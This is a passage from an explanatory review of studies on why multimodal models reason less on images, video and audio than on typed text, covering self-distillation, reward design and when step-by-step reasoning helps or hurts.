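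InternVL3-8B changed differently. Training on images of GSM8K arithmetic problems doubled its accuracy on MMLU images while its replies got shorter, probably because it copied out fewer questions. The training also raised its accuracy by 15 points on typed MMLU questions, which cover subjects such as law and history, and its replies to them grew from 4.8 words to 119.5.

Training on one subject sometimes transferred well to another. Training on MMLU alone cut Qwen3-VL-8B's gap on GSM8K from 62.85 points to 8.57, so the model can't simply have memorised how to handle pictures of arithmetic problems. On MMMU-Pro questions shown inside their pictures, no trained model's accuracy changed by more than 1.33 points, which suggests the training did little damage to other visual skills.

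Sun and colleagues ran each training configuration only once. Their significance tests account for chance in which questions were chosen, but not for differences between training runs. This matters little for a gain of 62 points, but a second run might give different results for the smaller changes on MMLU and ARC.

### Which part of the model needs training

Further runs on GSM8K varied which weights the training could change and whether it used the wrong replies as well as the correct ones.

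| What the researchers trained | Text (%) | Image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.56 | 30.71 |
| Language model only | 94.09 | 92.72 |
| Language model and vision encoder | 93.03 | 92.57 |
| Both, with wrong replies included | 93.71 | 91.28 |
| Vision encoder only | 93.25 | 85.29 |

Including the wrong replies lowered the score by 1.29 points. Sun and colleagues infer that the structure of the reasoning matters more than perfect correctness, and that the method might work on questions without known answers. But the test was easy. If the model did about as well on the training problems, only roughly 6% of its replies to them were wrong. A model that failed half the problems might learn a lot of bad reasoning from its own replies.

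Training only the language model worked as well as training both parts, so the original encoder must already have passed on enough information to solve nearly all the problems. But training only the encoder recovered 87% of the lost accuracy, so the original language model could solve most of the problems if it received slightly different visual tokens. Training the encoder may have made the visual tokens more like those for typed text, which already led the model to write out its work.

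The encoder-only run also shows roughly how noisy these scores are. Typed questions don't pass through the vision encoder, so text accuracy should have stayed the same, but it fell by 0.31 points, or about four problems.

### Step-Audio-R1's data and reward

StepFun used several stages to train its audio model to reason, and the *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* records how long the reasoning was during one of them. Only 10% of the audio examples in the initial training data contained reasoning. The rest had an empty pair of thinking tags.

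If the short-answer explanation is right, such a model should learn to leave the reasoning stage empty. StepFun countered this with rounds of self-distillation. The model answered questions that depended on pitch, rhythm or tone, and StepFun trained it on only the replies that were correct and logical and that referred to features of the sound. By the start of the reinforcement learning run plotted in the report, the model was writing about 3,000 tokens per audio question. The examples with empty reasoning hadn't prevented long reasoning, though we can't tell how much the model would have written without self-distillation.

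For reinforcement learning, StepFun used 2,000 text questions and 3,000 spoken ones. An answer to an audio question earned

R = 0.8 × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × (1 if reasoning is present, otherwise 0).

In StepFun's training, a correct answer without reasoning scored 0.8, and a wrong answer with reasoning scored 0.2. When StepFun removed the bonus for reasoning, the average length fell from about 3,000 tokens to under 1,500 within 60 rounds. With the bonus, it mostly stayed between 2,300 and 2,800. Accuracy on MMAU, which covers speech, sounds and music, was 76.5% without the bonus and 77.7% with it.

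StepFun calls this a collapse of reasoning and says that reinforcement learning drifts towards direct answers because they use the fewest tokens. However, the reward did not penalize length. Replies more likely became shorter because shorter ones were correct at least as often on the training questions. The average of nearly 1,500 tokens is also much longer than a direct answer, unless the model was skipping reasoning on half the questions and writing 3,000 tokens on the rest. The share of empty thinking stages would distinguish these cases, but the report plots only average length.

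The small difference in accuracy suggests that most of the lost tokens were unnecessary. If the scores came from 1,000 questions, 1.2 points would be 12 answers, which could easily be chance, and each score comes from a single training run. The training rewards don't show a clear benefit either, since both versions ended at about 0.75 to 0.80. If the plotted rewards include the reasoning bonus, the version that received it may have answered fewer training questions correctly, because a reward of 0.78 would then be 0.2 for reasoning plus 0.8 × 0.725, or 72.5% correct.

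The choice of questions also affected how long the model reasoned. In the main training, StepFun used questions that the model had answered correctly in three to six of eight attempts. When it used only questions that the model had failed in all eight, reasoning shrank to between 1,800 and 2,000 tokens and rewards became unstable. Some of those questions may be unanswerable, such as naming a car's make from the sound of its engine. Longer reasoning can't help with such questions, so training gives the model little reward for it.

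Experiments with images have had mixed results on whether shorter reasoning is worse. *DRT* (2026) found that rewarding only the final answer led a model to use shortcuts and guess, and that rewarding individual steps reduced this problem. *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to solve mazes using several kinds of worked solutions. Long solutions sped up learning but did not raise the final score much, and short ones often did better. Training on solutions that contained little more than a list of coordinates generalized best to mazes of other sizes.

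StepFun also found that, before correction, the model wrongly claimed in 6.76% of replies that it couldn't process sound. This habit more clearly comes from text training, since a text-only model might make the same claim. Self-distillation cut the rate to 2.63%, and training on 8,000 pairs of good and bad replies cut it to 0.02%.

### Matching speech to text, token by token

*CORD* (2026), from a team at Baidu, applies self-distillation to speech in a way that lets the model learn from its own mistakes. The model first answers a spoken question. At each token of that answer, the researchers compare its predictions with those it would make if the question had been typed:

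Dₜ = Σᵥ p(v | y₍<ₜ₎, audio) × log[p(v | y₍<ₜ₎, audio) / p(v | y₍<ₜ₎, text)]

Here *v* is a possible next token and y₍<ₜ₎ is the answer so far. Dₜ is zero when the two sets of predictions agree. Training reduces these differences, with extra weight on early tokens and on the 20 tokens where the predictions differ most. A separate reward encourages the model to reach the same answer for speech as for text.

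Most tokens barely differed. The large differences were often at words such as "Therefore" and at the letters of answer options, and were slightly more common near the start. The problem seems to be a few errors, some early enough to affect everything after them, more than a general failure to reason.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. Ordinary fine-tuning means training on fixed example replies.

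| Model | Typed, before training (%) | Spoken, before (%) | Spoken, ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Spoken, CORD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 40.47 | 20.73 | 33.68 | 36.20 |
| Step-Audio2 mini | 60.47 | 43.75 | 27.89 | 47.56 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on example replies raised one model's score by 13 points and lowered the other's by 16, so it doesn't reliably restore reasoning. Across three tests, CORD cut the average gap between speech and text scores by 41.6% for Qwen2-Audio and 44.8% for Step-Audio2 mini. Both gaps are measured against text scores from before training, so they wouldn't reveal a drop in text scores like Qwen3-VL-8B's on MMLU.

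Another approach is to reward answers to typed and spoken questions during the same training. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) uses groups of eight answers, four to the typed question and four to the spoken one. If all eight were scored against one average, the answers to the spoken question would usually fall below it, and training would keep discouraging them. The researchers therefore score each answer relative to others in the same modality.

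Training aimed at spoken input may not address a loss that comes from spoken output. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures that loss as a model's accuracy when it only writes minus its accuracy when it writes and speaks, using the same spoken questions. The researchers score the written answer in both cases, so an unclear voice can't affect the result.

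### Training on text to improve video and sound

Developers might be able to teach reasoning without pictures or recordings. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025) found that training on worked solutions to text-only problems also improved a model's answers about images. Text helped less in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where adding up to 100,000 text-only mathematics examples raised the model's MathVista score with step-by-step reasoning by at most 1.4 points, while adding ChartQA raised it by 5.5.

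In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on questions that combine video and sound. They first asked nine omni-modal models about single facts, such as something visible in a clip. They then built questions by combining facts that all nine models had identified correctly. Accuracy was 64.1% on two-step questions and 62.3% on three-step ones, so recognising the facts was often not enough to answer correctly.

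In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was trained on written scripts describing what viewers would see and hear, with multiple-choice questions about them. The model first learned to imitate worked solutions and was then trained with reinforcement learning. A comparison version went through the same two stages with real video and sound. The table gives averages over nine reasoning scores and seven perception scores.

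| Training | Reasoning | Perception |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.80 | 77.37 |
| Text, imitation only | 39.92 | 73.35 |
| Text, both stages | 49.39 | 76.41 |
| Video and sound, both stages | 47.37 | 79.07 |
| Text, then a little video and sound | 48.48 | 78.50 |

Training on text raised the reasoning average more than training on video and sound did, and took less than half the computing time. It slightly lowered perception, but a short final stage of training on real clips restored it. Training on scripts that a text-only model had generated from scratch worked nearly as well, with a reasoning average of 47.50.

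Training the model to imitate worked solutions did almost nothing by itself. If the model's main problem had been that it didn't write steps, seeing thousands of them should have helped more. The kind of text also made a large difference. After the same first stage, reinforcement learning on general and mathematical questions reached only 41.97. The scripts trained the model to keep track of people and events across scenes, which the video tests require, so it may have learned those skills rather than a general habit of reasoning.

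The gains were smaller and less even for some other models. Qwen3-Omni-30B, which received only the imitation stage, gained 2.58 points on average. All of that gain came from one test of how to respond in social situations, where its score rose 26.93 points. Its other eight scores fell by about half a point on average.

Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy but did not compare results on the same questions presented as text and as video. Text training may have improved reasoning equally in every modality, which would be useful but would leave the modality gap unchanged.

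A model that writes more about a recording may also pay less attention to it. In *Escape the Language Prior*, Xiao, Shao and colleagues (2026) tracked how much of an omni-modal model's attention went to the audio as it reasoned. The share fell as the reasoning grew longer and was close to zero near the end, when the model was working mainly from its own earlier description. If that description is wrong, for example because the model mistook a harpsichord for a piano, every later step builds on the mistake. Their training method puts more weight on tokens whose prediction depends on the audio and penalises low attention to the audio late in the reasoning.

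### What a successful repair says about the cause

Self-distillation restored both Qwen3-VL-8B's written steps and its accuracy on GSM8K images. This is good evidence that the model had the ability but wasn't using it. It is weaker evidence about why the model wasn't using it, because quite different fixes also work. Training only the vision encoder recovered most of the loss, and so did printing a request for steps in the image.

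*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) makes the speech input to a language model more closely resemble text. With fewer than 300 hours of audio, its 7-billion-parameter model reached an average gap of 0.7% between text and speech performance on tests that mostly need little or moderate reasoning. On tests that need more, its gap was still the smallest of the models compared, while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's average gap grew from 3.1% to 19.7%. If changing the input can remove most of a gap, the model may have been reasoning less because the input was unfamiliar, rather than because it had learned to answer speech briefly.

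Missing steps explain InternVL3-8B's results even less well. Training on MMLU cut its GSM8K gap from 35.48 points to 2.20, while its average reply to a GSM8K image grew only from 142.0 to 149.7 words. Based on the lengths of its right and wrot replies, it solved about 86% of the image problems after training, up from 42.53%. Since the replies were hardly any longer, something about their content must have improved.

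Self-distillation also gives a model worked solutions, practice with plain images of text, and practice with the answer format, all at once. To separate their effects, researchers could train one copy of Qwen3-VL-8B on GSM8K images with full solutions and another on the same images with only the correct answers. If both improved equally, the improvement would not depend on the written steps. Sun and colleagues say that answers alone are not enough because they lack the intermediate steps, but they don't report a run that tests this.

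Even that experiment would test only the repair. To find out whether short examples caused the habit, researchers would have to start from a model that hasn't yet learned to answer questions about images, train copies of it on short or long answers, and then give each copy the same questions as text and as images, without mentioning step-by-step reasoning in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the training answers, but their model had already learned from earlier image data, and their prompts always told it whether to reason.

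## Whether step-by-step answers are better than direct ones on images, video and sound

A direct answer is a fault only if step-by-step reasoning would have improved it. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same image, video or recording twice, once asking it to reason first and once not. The results depend more on what the question asks than on whether the input is an image, a video or a sound.

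### Text-like and perceptual questions

A question is text-like if a written version of the input would contain everything needed to answer it. The hiking problem is text-like even when it is shown as a picture. A question is perceptual if its answer depends on something the model has to see or hear, such as which of two cars is nearer or whether a voice sounds tired. Many questions are both, such as a geometry problem where the model has to read the angles off a diagram before it can do the algebra.

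Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested whether a model still needs the image when the prompt gives the necessary details in words. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-32B pictures of six or seven coloured shapes and asked it to reason step by step and count the shapes of one colour. Blocking its access to the visual tokens while it wrote lowered its accuracy. When the prompt also listed every shape with its colour and position, blocking the image made no difference. When the list left out the colours, accuracy still fell.

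Once the right details are in text, written steps can help with the rest as they do with typed questions. This fits the earlier results on rendered text, where asking Qwen3-VL-8B for steps restored most of the accuracy it had lost. But those results are only weak evidence about photographs, films and sounds.

### Gains and losses by type of image question

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, compared reasoned and direct answers from 14 models on 12 kinds of image task. The models had no thinking stage and ranged from small open-weight ones to GPT-4.1. One prompt told the model to answer directly, and the other told it to think first. The table gives the average change in score when the models reasoned.

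| Task | Change with reasoning (points) |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1 |
| Comparing several images | +4.9 |
| Science | +2.9 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3 |
| Locating an object (grounding) | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 |

On logic and algorithm puzzles, larger models tended to gain and smaller ones to lose.

One of the mathematics problems shows how steps can help. Four angles on a straight line are labelled x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose 168 for x when asked for a direct answer. When it reasoned step by step, it added the fractions, set the sum equal to 180 and correctly got 144. Once it had read the four labels, it no longer needed the picture. Comparing several images can also become much like a text problem, because the models tended to describe each image in words and then reason from the descriptions.

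Counting is different. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked how many items a picture contained, it listed seven vehicles and answered 7, but there were nine. It counted its list correctly, but writing the list didn't help it find the other two.

Reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct answer. In one puzzle, a hexagon contained the numbers 6, 4, 7, 1 and 9 and a question mark. Answering directly, GPT-4o correctly gave 3 (6 + 4, 7 + 3 and 1 + 9 all make 10). When it reasoned step by step, it tried sums and averages, found no pattern, and settled on 8.

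The averages are less precise than they look. Each task had 200 questions, or 300 for grounding, so the gain of 2.9 points in science amounts to about six questions per model. Averaging over 14 models doesn't remove the effect of which questions Jin and colleagues happened to pick, because every model answered the same ones. Both grounding prompts also asked for an option letter, although the task calls for coordinates, so confusion about the format may have affected those scores.

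Even in mathematics, how well a model reads the picture limits how much step-by-step reasoning helps. Jin and colleagues had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, break mathematics and logic problems into smaller questions, some about the picture and some that needed only text. Models scored about 20 points lower on the picture questions than on the text questions, and their picture scores better predicted how well they did on the full problems.

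Training a model to reason didn't reliably add much either. Open-weight reasoning models were often only slightly better on average than the models they were built from. Jin and colleagues suggest that developers trained them too narrowly on mathematics. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking outscored Gemini 2.0 Flash by much more, 24.7 points on algorithm puzzles, so the open models' weak results may reflect their training more than a limit on reasoning about images.

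### Spatial questions and the blank-image test

In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) looked at questions about position, depth and movement, mostly in real scenes. The table gives average accuracy on 13 test sets.

| Model | No request for steps (%) | Request for steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.52 | 55.95 |
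| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.68 | 59.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.11 | 64.50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 42.81 | 42.23 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.39 | 61.91 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 38.33 | 37.18 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 65.35 | 62.26 |
| GPT-4o | 65.05 | 65.56 |
| GPT-5 | 69.65 | 69.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.78 | 69.86 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.86 | 60.63 |

All seven open-weight models in the table did worse when asked to reason step by step, by 2.5 points on average (Kancheti and colleagues report 3%). The commercial GPT models' scores rose or fell by about a point or less, so the word "degrades" in the paper's title describes the open-weight models better.

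More than half of InternVL3.5-38B's drop in score came from two of the 13 test sets. On one of them, MMSI-Bench, its score fell from 30.6% to 12.7%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 25.7% on that set when given a blank image, so 12.7% suggests that many of InternVL3.5-38B's step-by-step replies contained no usable answer.

The prompt that didn't ask for steps told the model it was a spatial-reasoning assistant and asked it to select an option, but didn't forbid written reasoning. Some models may have written out their reasoning anyway, and the GPT-5 models may have used hidden thinking under both prompts. The comparison therefore tests the effect of asking for steps, not whether step-by-step answers are better than direct ones.

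To investigate why reasoning hurts performance, Kancheti and colleagues replaced every picture with a plain gray one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was now always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.41% of the time when it wasn't asked to reason step by step and 43.4% of the time when it was. Eight reasoning models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it between 5.55% and 47.73% of the time. When one of them, ViGoRL, was asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, it wrote that the entrance "appears to be at the bottom of the image", gave coordinates and answered "below".

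A model that writes several sentences about a scene seems more likely to treat the scene as real. But some of the prompts discouraged the correct answer. ViGoRL's reasoning prompt told the model to select the most relevant option if the answer was unclear, and the prompt for one of the test sets told every model never to refuse. The language model that scored the replies was also instructed to record no choice if a reply said "Cannot determine". If Kancheti and colleagues kept that rule for the blank images, the scoring model would have marked correct replies wrong when they left out the option's letter.

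Jin and colleagues found something similar when they covered the important parts of pictures with mosaics. The reasoning models expressed more doubt about what they saw but still rarely declined to answer.

### Questions that combine several judgements

Some purely visual questions do need steps. In *From Perception to Integration*, Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) drew simple scenes and first asked four models for single judgements, such as the colour of a marked shape or which side had more dots. With thinking turned off, the models averaged between 87.2% and 91.4%. The researchers then combined the judgements by asking which side of a picture had more red circles, when each side held 8 to 12 red and blue shapes, all partly hidden.

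Direct answers to this question were right 58.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With thinking on, average accuracy rose to 75.5%, and Qwen3.5-9B went from 66.5% to 94.0%. Gemma-4-12B's accuracy fell by three points, but it reached the output limit without an answer in 42% of its runs.

The pictures came in pairs, with the colours rearranged in the second so that the other side was correct. The models got both pictures right in 21.0% of pairs without thinking and 61.8% with thinking. Guessing independently on each picture would get both right in 25% of pairs, so the models without thinking often gave the same answer when the correct side changed.

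This task involves counting, which models did worse with reasoning in Jin and colleagues' tests. Xu and colleagues used newer models with a built-in thinking stage, which may explain part of the difference. Their question also has more parts. A model has to identify each shape, match it with a colour and a side, and compare two totals, and it can write down each result before moving on. Counting all the vehicles in a picture produces fewer intermediate results to write down.

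### Why long replies are wrong more often

Several of these studies report more errors when the reasoning is longer. This can happen even when the reasoning helps, because models write more on hard questions.

Comparing a model's long replies with its short ones mostly compares hard questions with easy ones, so it doesn't show whether writing out steps helps. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions in about 50 words each and gets 90 right, then answers 100 hard ones in about 500 words each and gets 40 right. Its long replies are wrong six times as often as its short ones. But if it would have solved only 25 of the hard questions by answering directly, the long replies gave it 15 more correct answers. Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers to typed GSM8K problems were more than five times as long as its right ones, even though written steps help most with arithmetic.

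A fairer test stops the same reasoning at different points, so that the question doesn't change. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) did this with three open-weight reasoning models, stopping the reasoning at a comma, full stop or line break and making the model answer immediately. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two tests that depend heavily on looking closely at the image, final accuracy was more than two points below the peak, erasing almost all the gain from reasoning. Difficulty can't explain a fall on the same questions, but treating the highest of several noisy scores as the peak makes the fall look somewhat larger.

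Tian and colleagues also sorted the errors of one model, Vision-R1. Misreading the picture accounted for 55.23% of them and faulty logic for 33.05%. The model had often reached the right answer before it misread the picture. They put the share of these recoverable misreadings at 32.35%, but elsewhere call them a majority of misreadings, which would fit if 32.35% is a share of all errors. They describe the measure as loose, since a model that has to answer at many points will sometimes pick the right option by luck.

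Their explanation is "visual forgetting", meaning that the model's attention to the picture fades as its reasoning gets longer. Xiao and colleagues found the same with audio. Showing the picture again four times during the reasoning raised final accuracy by about 1.5 points, which supports this explanation. But falling attention isn't harmful in itself. In Osaka and colleagues' experiments, blocking the image reduced accuracy much less when the model had already written down the colours it needed.

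### Stopping the reasoning early

Xu and colleagues turned the same idea into a way to save computation. Every 256 thinking tokens, a small detector estimates whether the model could already answer correctly:

r = σ(w · [h, d, t/B] + b)

Here *h* is the model's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network, and *d* is how much it has changed since the last check. *t* is the number of thinking tokens so far, and *B* is the limit of 6,144. The function σ turns the result into a score *r* between 0 and 1. To set the weights *w* and *b*, the researchers cut off recorded reasoning at each check, made the model answer and noted whether the answer was right. When *r* passes a chosen threshold, the system ends the thinking and asks for the answer.

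On MMStar, this cut the average reasoning length from 1,650 tokens to 345, or by 79.1%, and accuracy rose from 61.69% to 64.82%. On RealWorldQA, which asks about photographs, it cut reasoning length by 74.5%, and accuracy rose from 66.01% to 69.31%.

Xu and colleagues' breakdown shows that the extra reasoning mostly wasn't making the answers worse. The next table adds up their counts for all four models, split by whether the model finished its reasoning when nobody stopped it.

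| Test | Full reasoning | Replies | Change in correct answers with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | Finished | 5,251 | −149 |
| MMStar | Unfinished at the limit | 749 | +337 |
| RealWorldQA | Finished | 2,836 | −9 |
| RealWorldQA | Unfinished at the limit | 224 | +110 |

The gains from early stopping came from replies that would otherwise have hit the limit. Where the model would have finished, stopping it early lost 2.8 points on MMStar and almost nothing on RealWorldQA. The extra reasoning on MMStar therefore helped slightly when the model finished, but it was long for such a small gain. Unlike the other models, Gemma-4-12B gained from early stopping even on replies it would have finished.

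The detector stopped the two Qwen models at the first check on about 94% of MMStar questions, so for them it acted much like a fixed 256-token limit. The experiment also does not show that direct answers would have been as good, because most of the shortened replies still had 256 tokens of reasoning.

### Video

Prompting models to reason has made little difference to their accuracy on questions about videos. *MMR-V* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,257 multiple-choice questions about 317 YouTube videos, using questions that a model can't answer from a single moment. One question requires the model to notice that a magician has two lighters hidden in his hand. The next table gives overall accuracy for some of the models.

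| Model | No reasoning prompt (%) | Reasoning prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.1 | 32.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.6 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 55.0 |
| o3 | 59.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5 | 60.6 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3 | 63.2 |

Zhu and colleagues report that asking models to reason step by step raised scores by 0.88 points on average, but the overall scores they print show an average gain of about 0.3 points across 22 model set-ups. The six set-ups in which the model already reasons before it replies lost 0.7 points on average, and the other 16 gained 0.7. Those 16 are the better test, because asking a model to think is unlikely to help if it already does, but even their gain is tiny.

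They also report that thinking models gain only 2.4 points over their ordinary versions. This equals the difference between Gemini 2.0 Flash (42.6%) and its thinking version (45.0%). When both were given a reasoning prompt, the ordinary version scored slightly higher.

The reasoning may have helped so little because only about 10% of it analysed what the video showed. Most of the rest discussed the wording of the question and the options. The models that scored highest spent more of their reasoning on parts of the video that the question didn't mention. If a model misses the frame it needs to answer the question, it can't make up for that by comparing the options more carefully.

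de Vries, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering*, studied questions about people's intentions, emotions and honesty in video with sound. They compared two models that started out as Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. HumanOmniV2, from another team, had learned to summarise the scene and reason before answering. De Vries and colleagues trained the other on the same questions to output only the letter of the answer. They tested both on a cleaned-up set of social questions, IntentBench-Prime, and on two broader sets.

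| Test | Before training (%) | Trained to reason (%) | Trained to answer directly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentBench-Prime (hard) | 63.2 | 66.9 | 70.4 |
| WorldSense | 45.4 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Daily-Omni | 62.1 | 58.5 | 65.2 |

The direct model used 2 tokens and 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 527 tokens and 8.3 seconds for the reasoning model. This is good evidence that a developer should try plain training on answers first, but weaker evidence that reasoning step by step does harm, because the two models were also trained differently. When de Vries and colleagues updated all the language model's weights instead of adding a small set, their direct model scored 69.0%, 46.7% and 62.1%, so its lead on WorldSense disappeared.

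The models needed surprisingly little from the videos to answer these social questions. A version that received only a written description of each video scored 68.6%, against 69.5% for a version trained on the same questions with the video itself. A third version, given only the question and its options, still reached 62.0%. Most of these questions are therefore text-like by the definition above, yet reasoning didn't help, so being text-like is not enough for reasoning to help. The answer also has to depend on intermediate results that are worth writing down, as in a sum, and a judgement that someone looks embarrassed may not have any.

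### Sound

The least favorable results for step-by-step reasoning come from research on sound. In *When Scaling Fails*, Mao, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three reinforcement-learning methods on MMAU, a test of speech, sounds and music. For two of the methods, the version trained to answer directly beat the version trained to reason first. For the third, the two versions scored about the same.

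To find out why, Mao and colleagues checked which sounds each model mentioned in its reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a description of every recording, then compared the reasoning with it and sorted the sounds. They defined perception accuracy as

matched / (matched + hallucinated + misused + neutral)

Matched sounds are in the recording and help to answer the question. Hallucinated sounds are either absent from the recording or misidentified. The model identifies misused sounds correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from them. Neutral sounds are in the recording but irrelevant to the question.

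In the four open-weight models that Mao and colleagues plotted, perception accuracy and the share of correct answers both declined as the reasoning got longer, and eventually fell to zero. They call this "audio perception decay". Two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Audio, showed no such decline.

The plots sort replies by length, so they have the same problem as the invented example above. Recordings that are hard to make out may lead to both long replies and wrong answers. The stable results for the commercial models suggest that difficulty doesn't fully explain the link between the two, unless those models write about as much for easy recordings as for hard ones.

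The formula also gives lower scores to more thorough replies. A reply that mentions only a bark and a slamming door, both of which matter, scores 100%, but one that adds the rain and a passing car scores 50%, even though those sounds are also in the recording. Cutting the same reasoning short at several points, as Tian and colleagues did with images, would be a better test of whether hearing gets worse as reasoning gets longer.

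Better perception scores didn't always lead to more accurate answers. Mao and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to describe the relevant sounds first, reason in small steps and then check its work. Its perception accuracy rose from 31.74% to 63.51%, the highest of any model they tested. On MMAR, the question set they used, it answered 60.32% correctly, up from 55.20%. Omni-R1, which was also built on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B but trained to answer directly, got 62.10%.

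In the *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report*, StepFun argues instead that earlier audio models did worse when they reasoned because they reasoned from text rather than sound. Asked why a song is sad, such a model might cite "lyrics mentioning sadness" instead of the minor key and falling melody. StepFun calls this "textual surrogate reasoning" and blames training data in which text-only models had written the reasoning. To fix it, StepFun used self-distillation on questions about pitch, rhythm and tone, plus the reward for reasoning.

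If this is right, Step-Audio-R1 should improve most on questions about how something sounds. The next table compares it with its predecessor.

| Test | Step-Audio 2 (%) | Step-Audio-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio (spoken logic) | 59.1 | 98.7 |
| Spoken MQA (spoken mathematics) | 88.8 | 95.2 |
| Wild Speech (conversation) | 51.1 | 70.6 |
| MMSU (audio understanding) | 64.3 | 75.9 |
| MMAU (speech, sounds and music) | 78.0 | 77.7 |

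The largest gain by far was on spoken logic questions, which are text-like, so reasoning about the transcript is the right approach. The score didn't rise on MMAU, where many questions depend on the sound itself. The 11.6-point gain on MMSU better supports StepFun's account. But the two models differ in more than their reasoning, so we can't tell from the table how much of any gain came from reasoning.

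Mao and colleagues' results give StepFun some further support. Step-Audio-R1 answered 67.4% of the MMAR questions correctly and left out only 6.77% of the sounds it needed to answer them, while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B left out 57.37%. But Step-Audio-R1 is also much larger, with a 32-billion-parameter language model. Running it on the same recordings with its thinking turned off would show how much of its accuracy depends on the reasoning.
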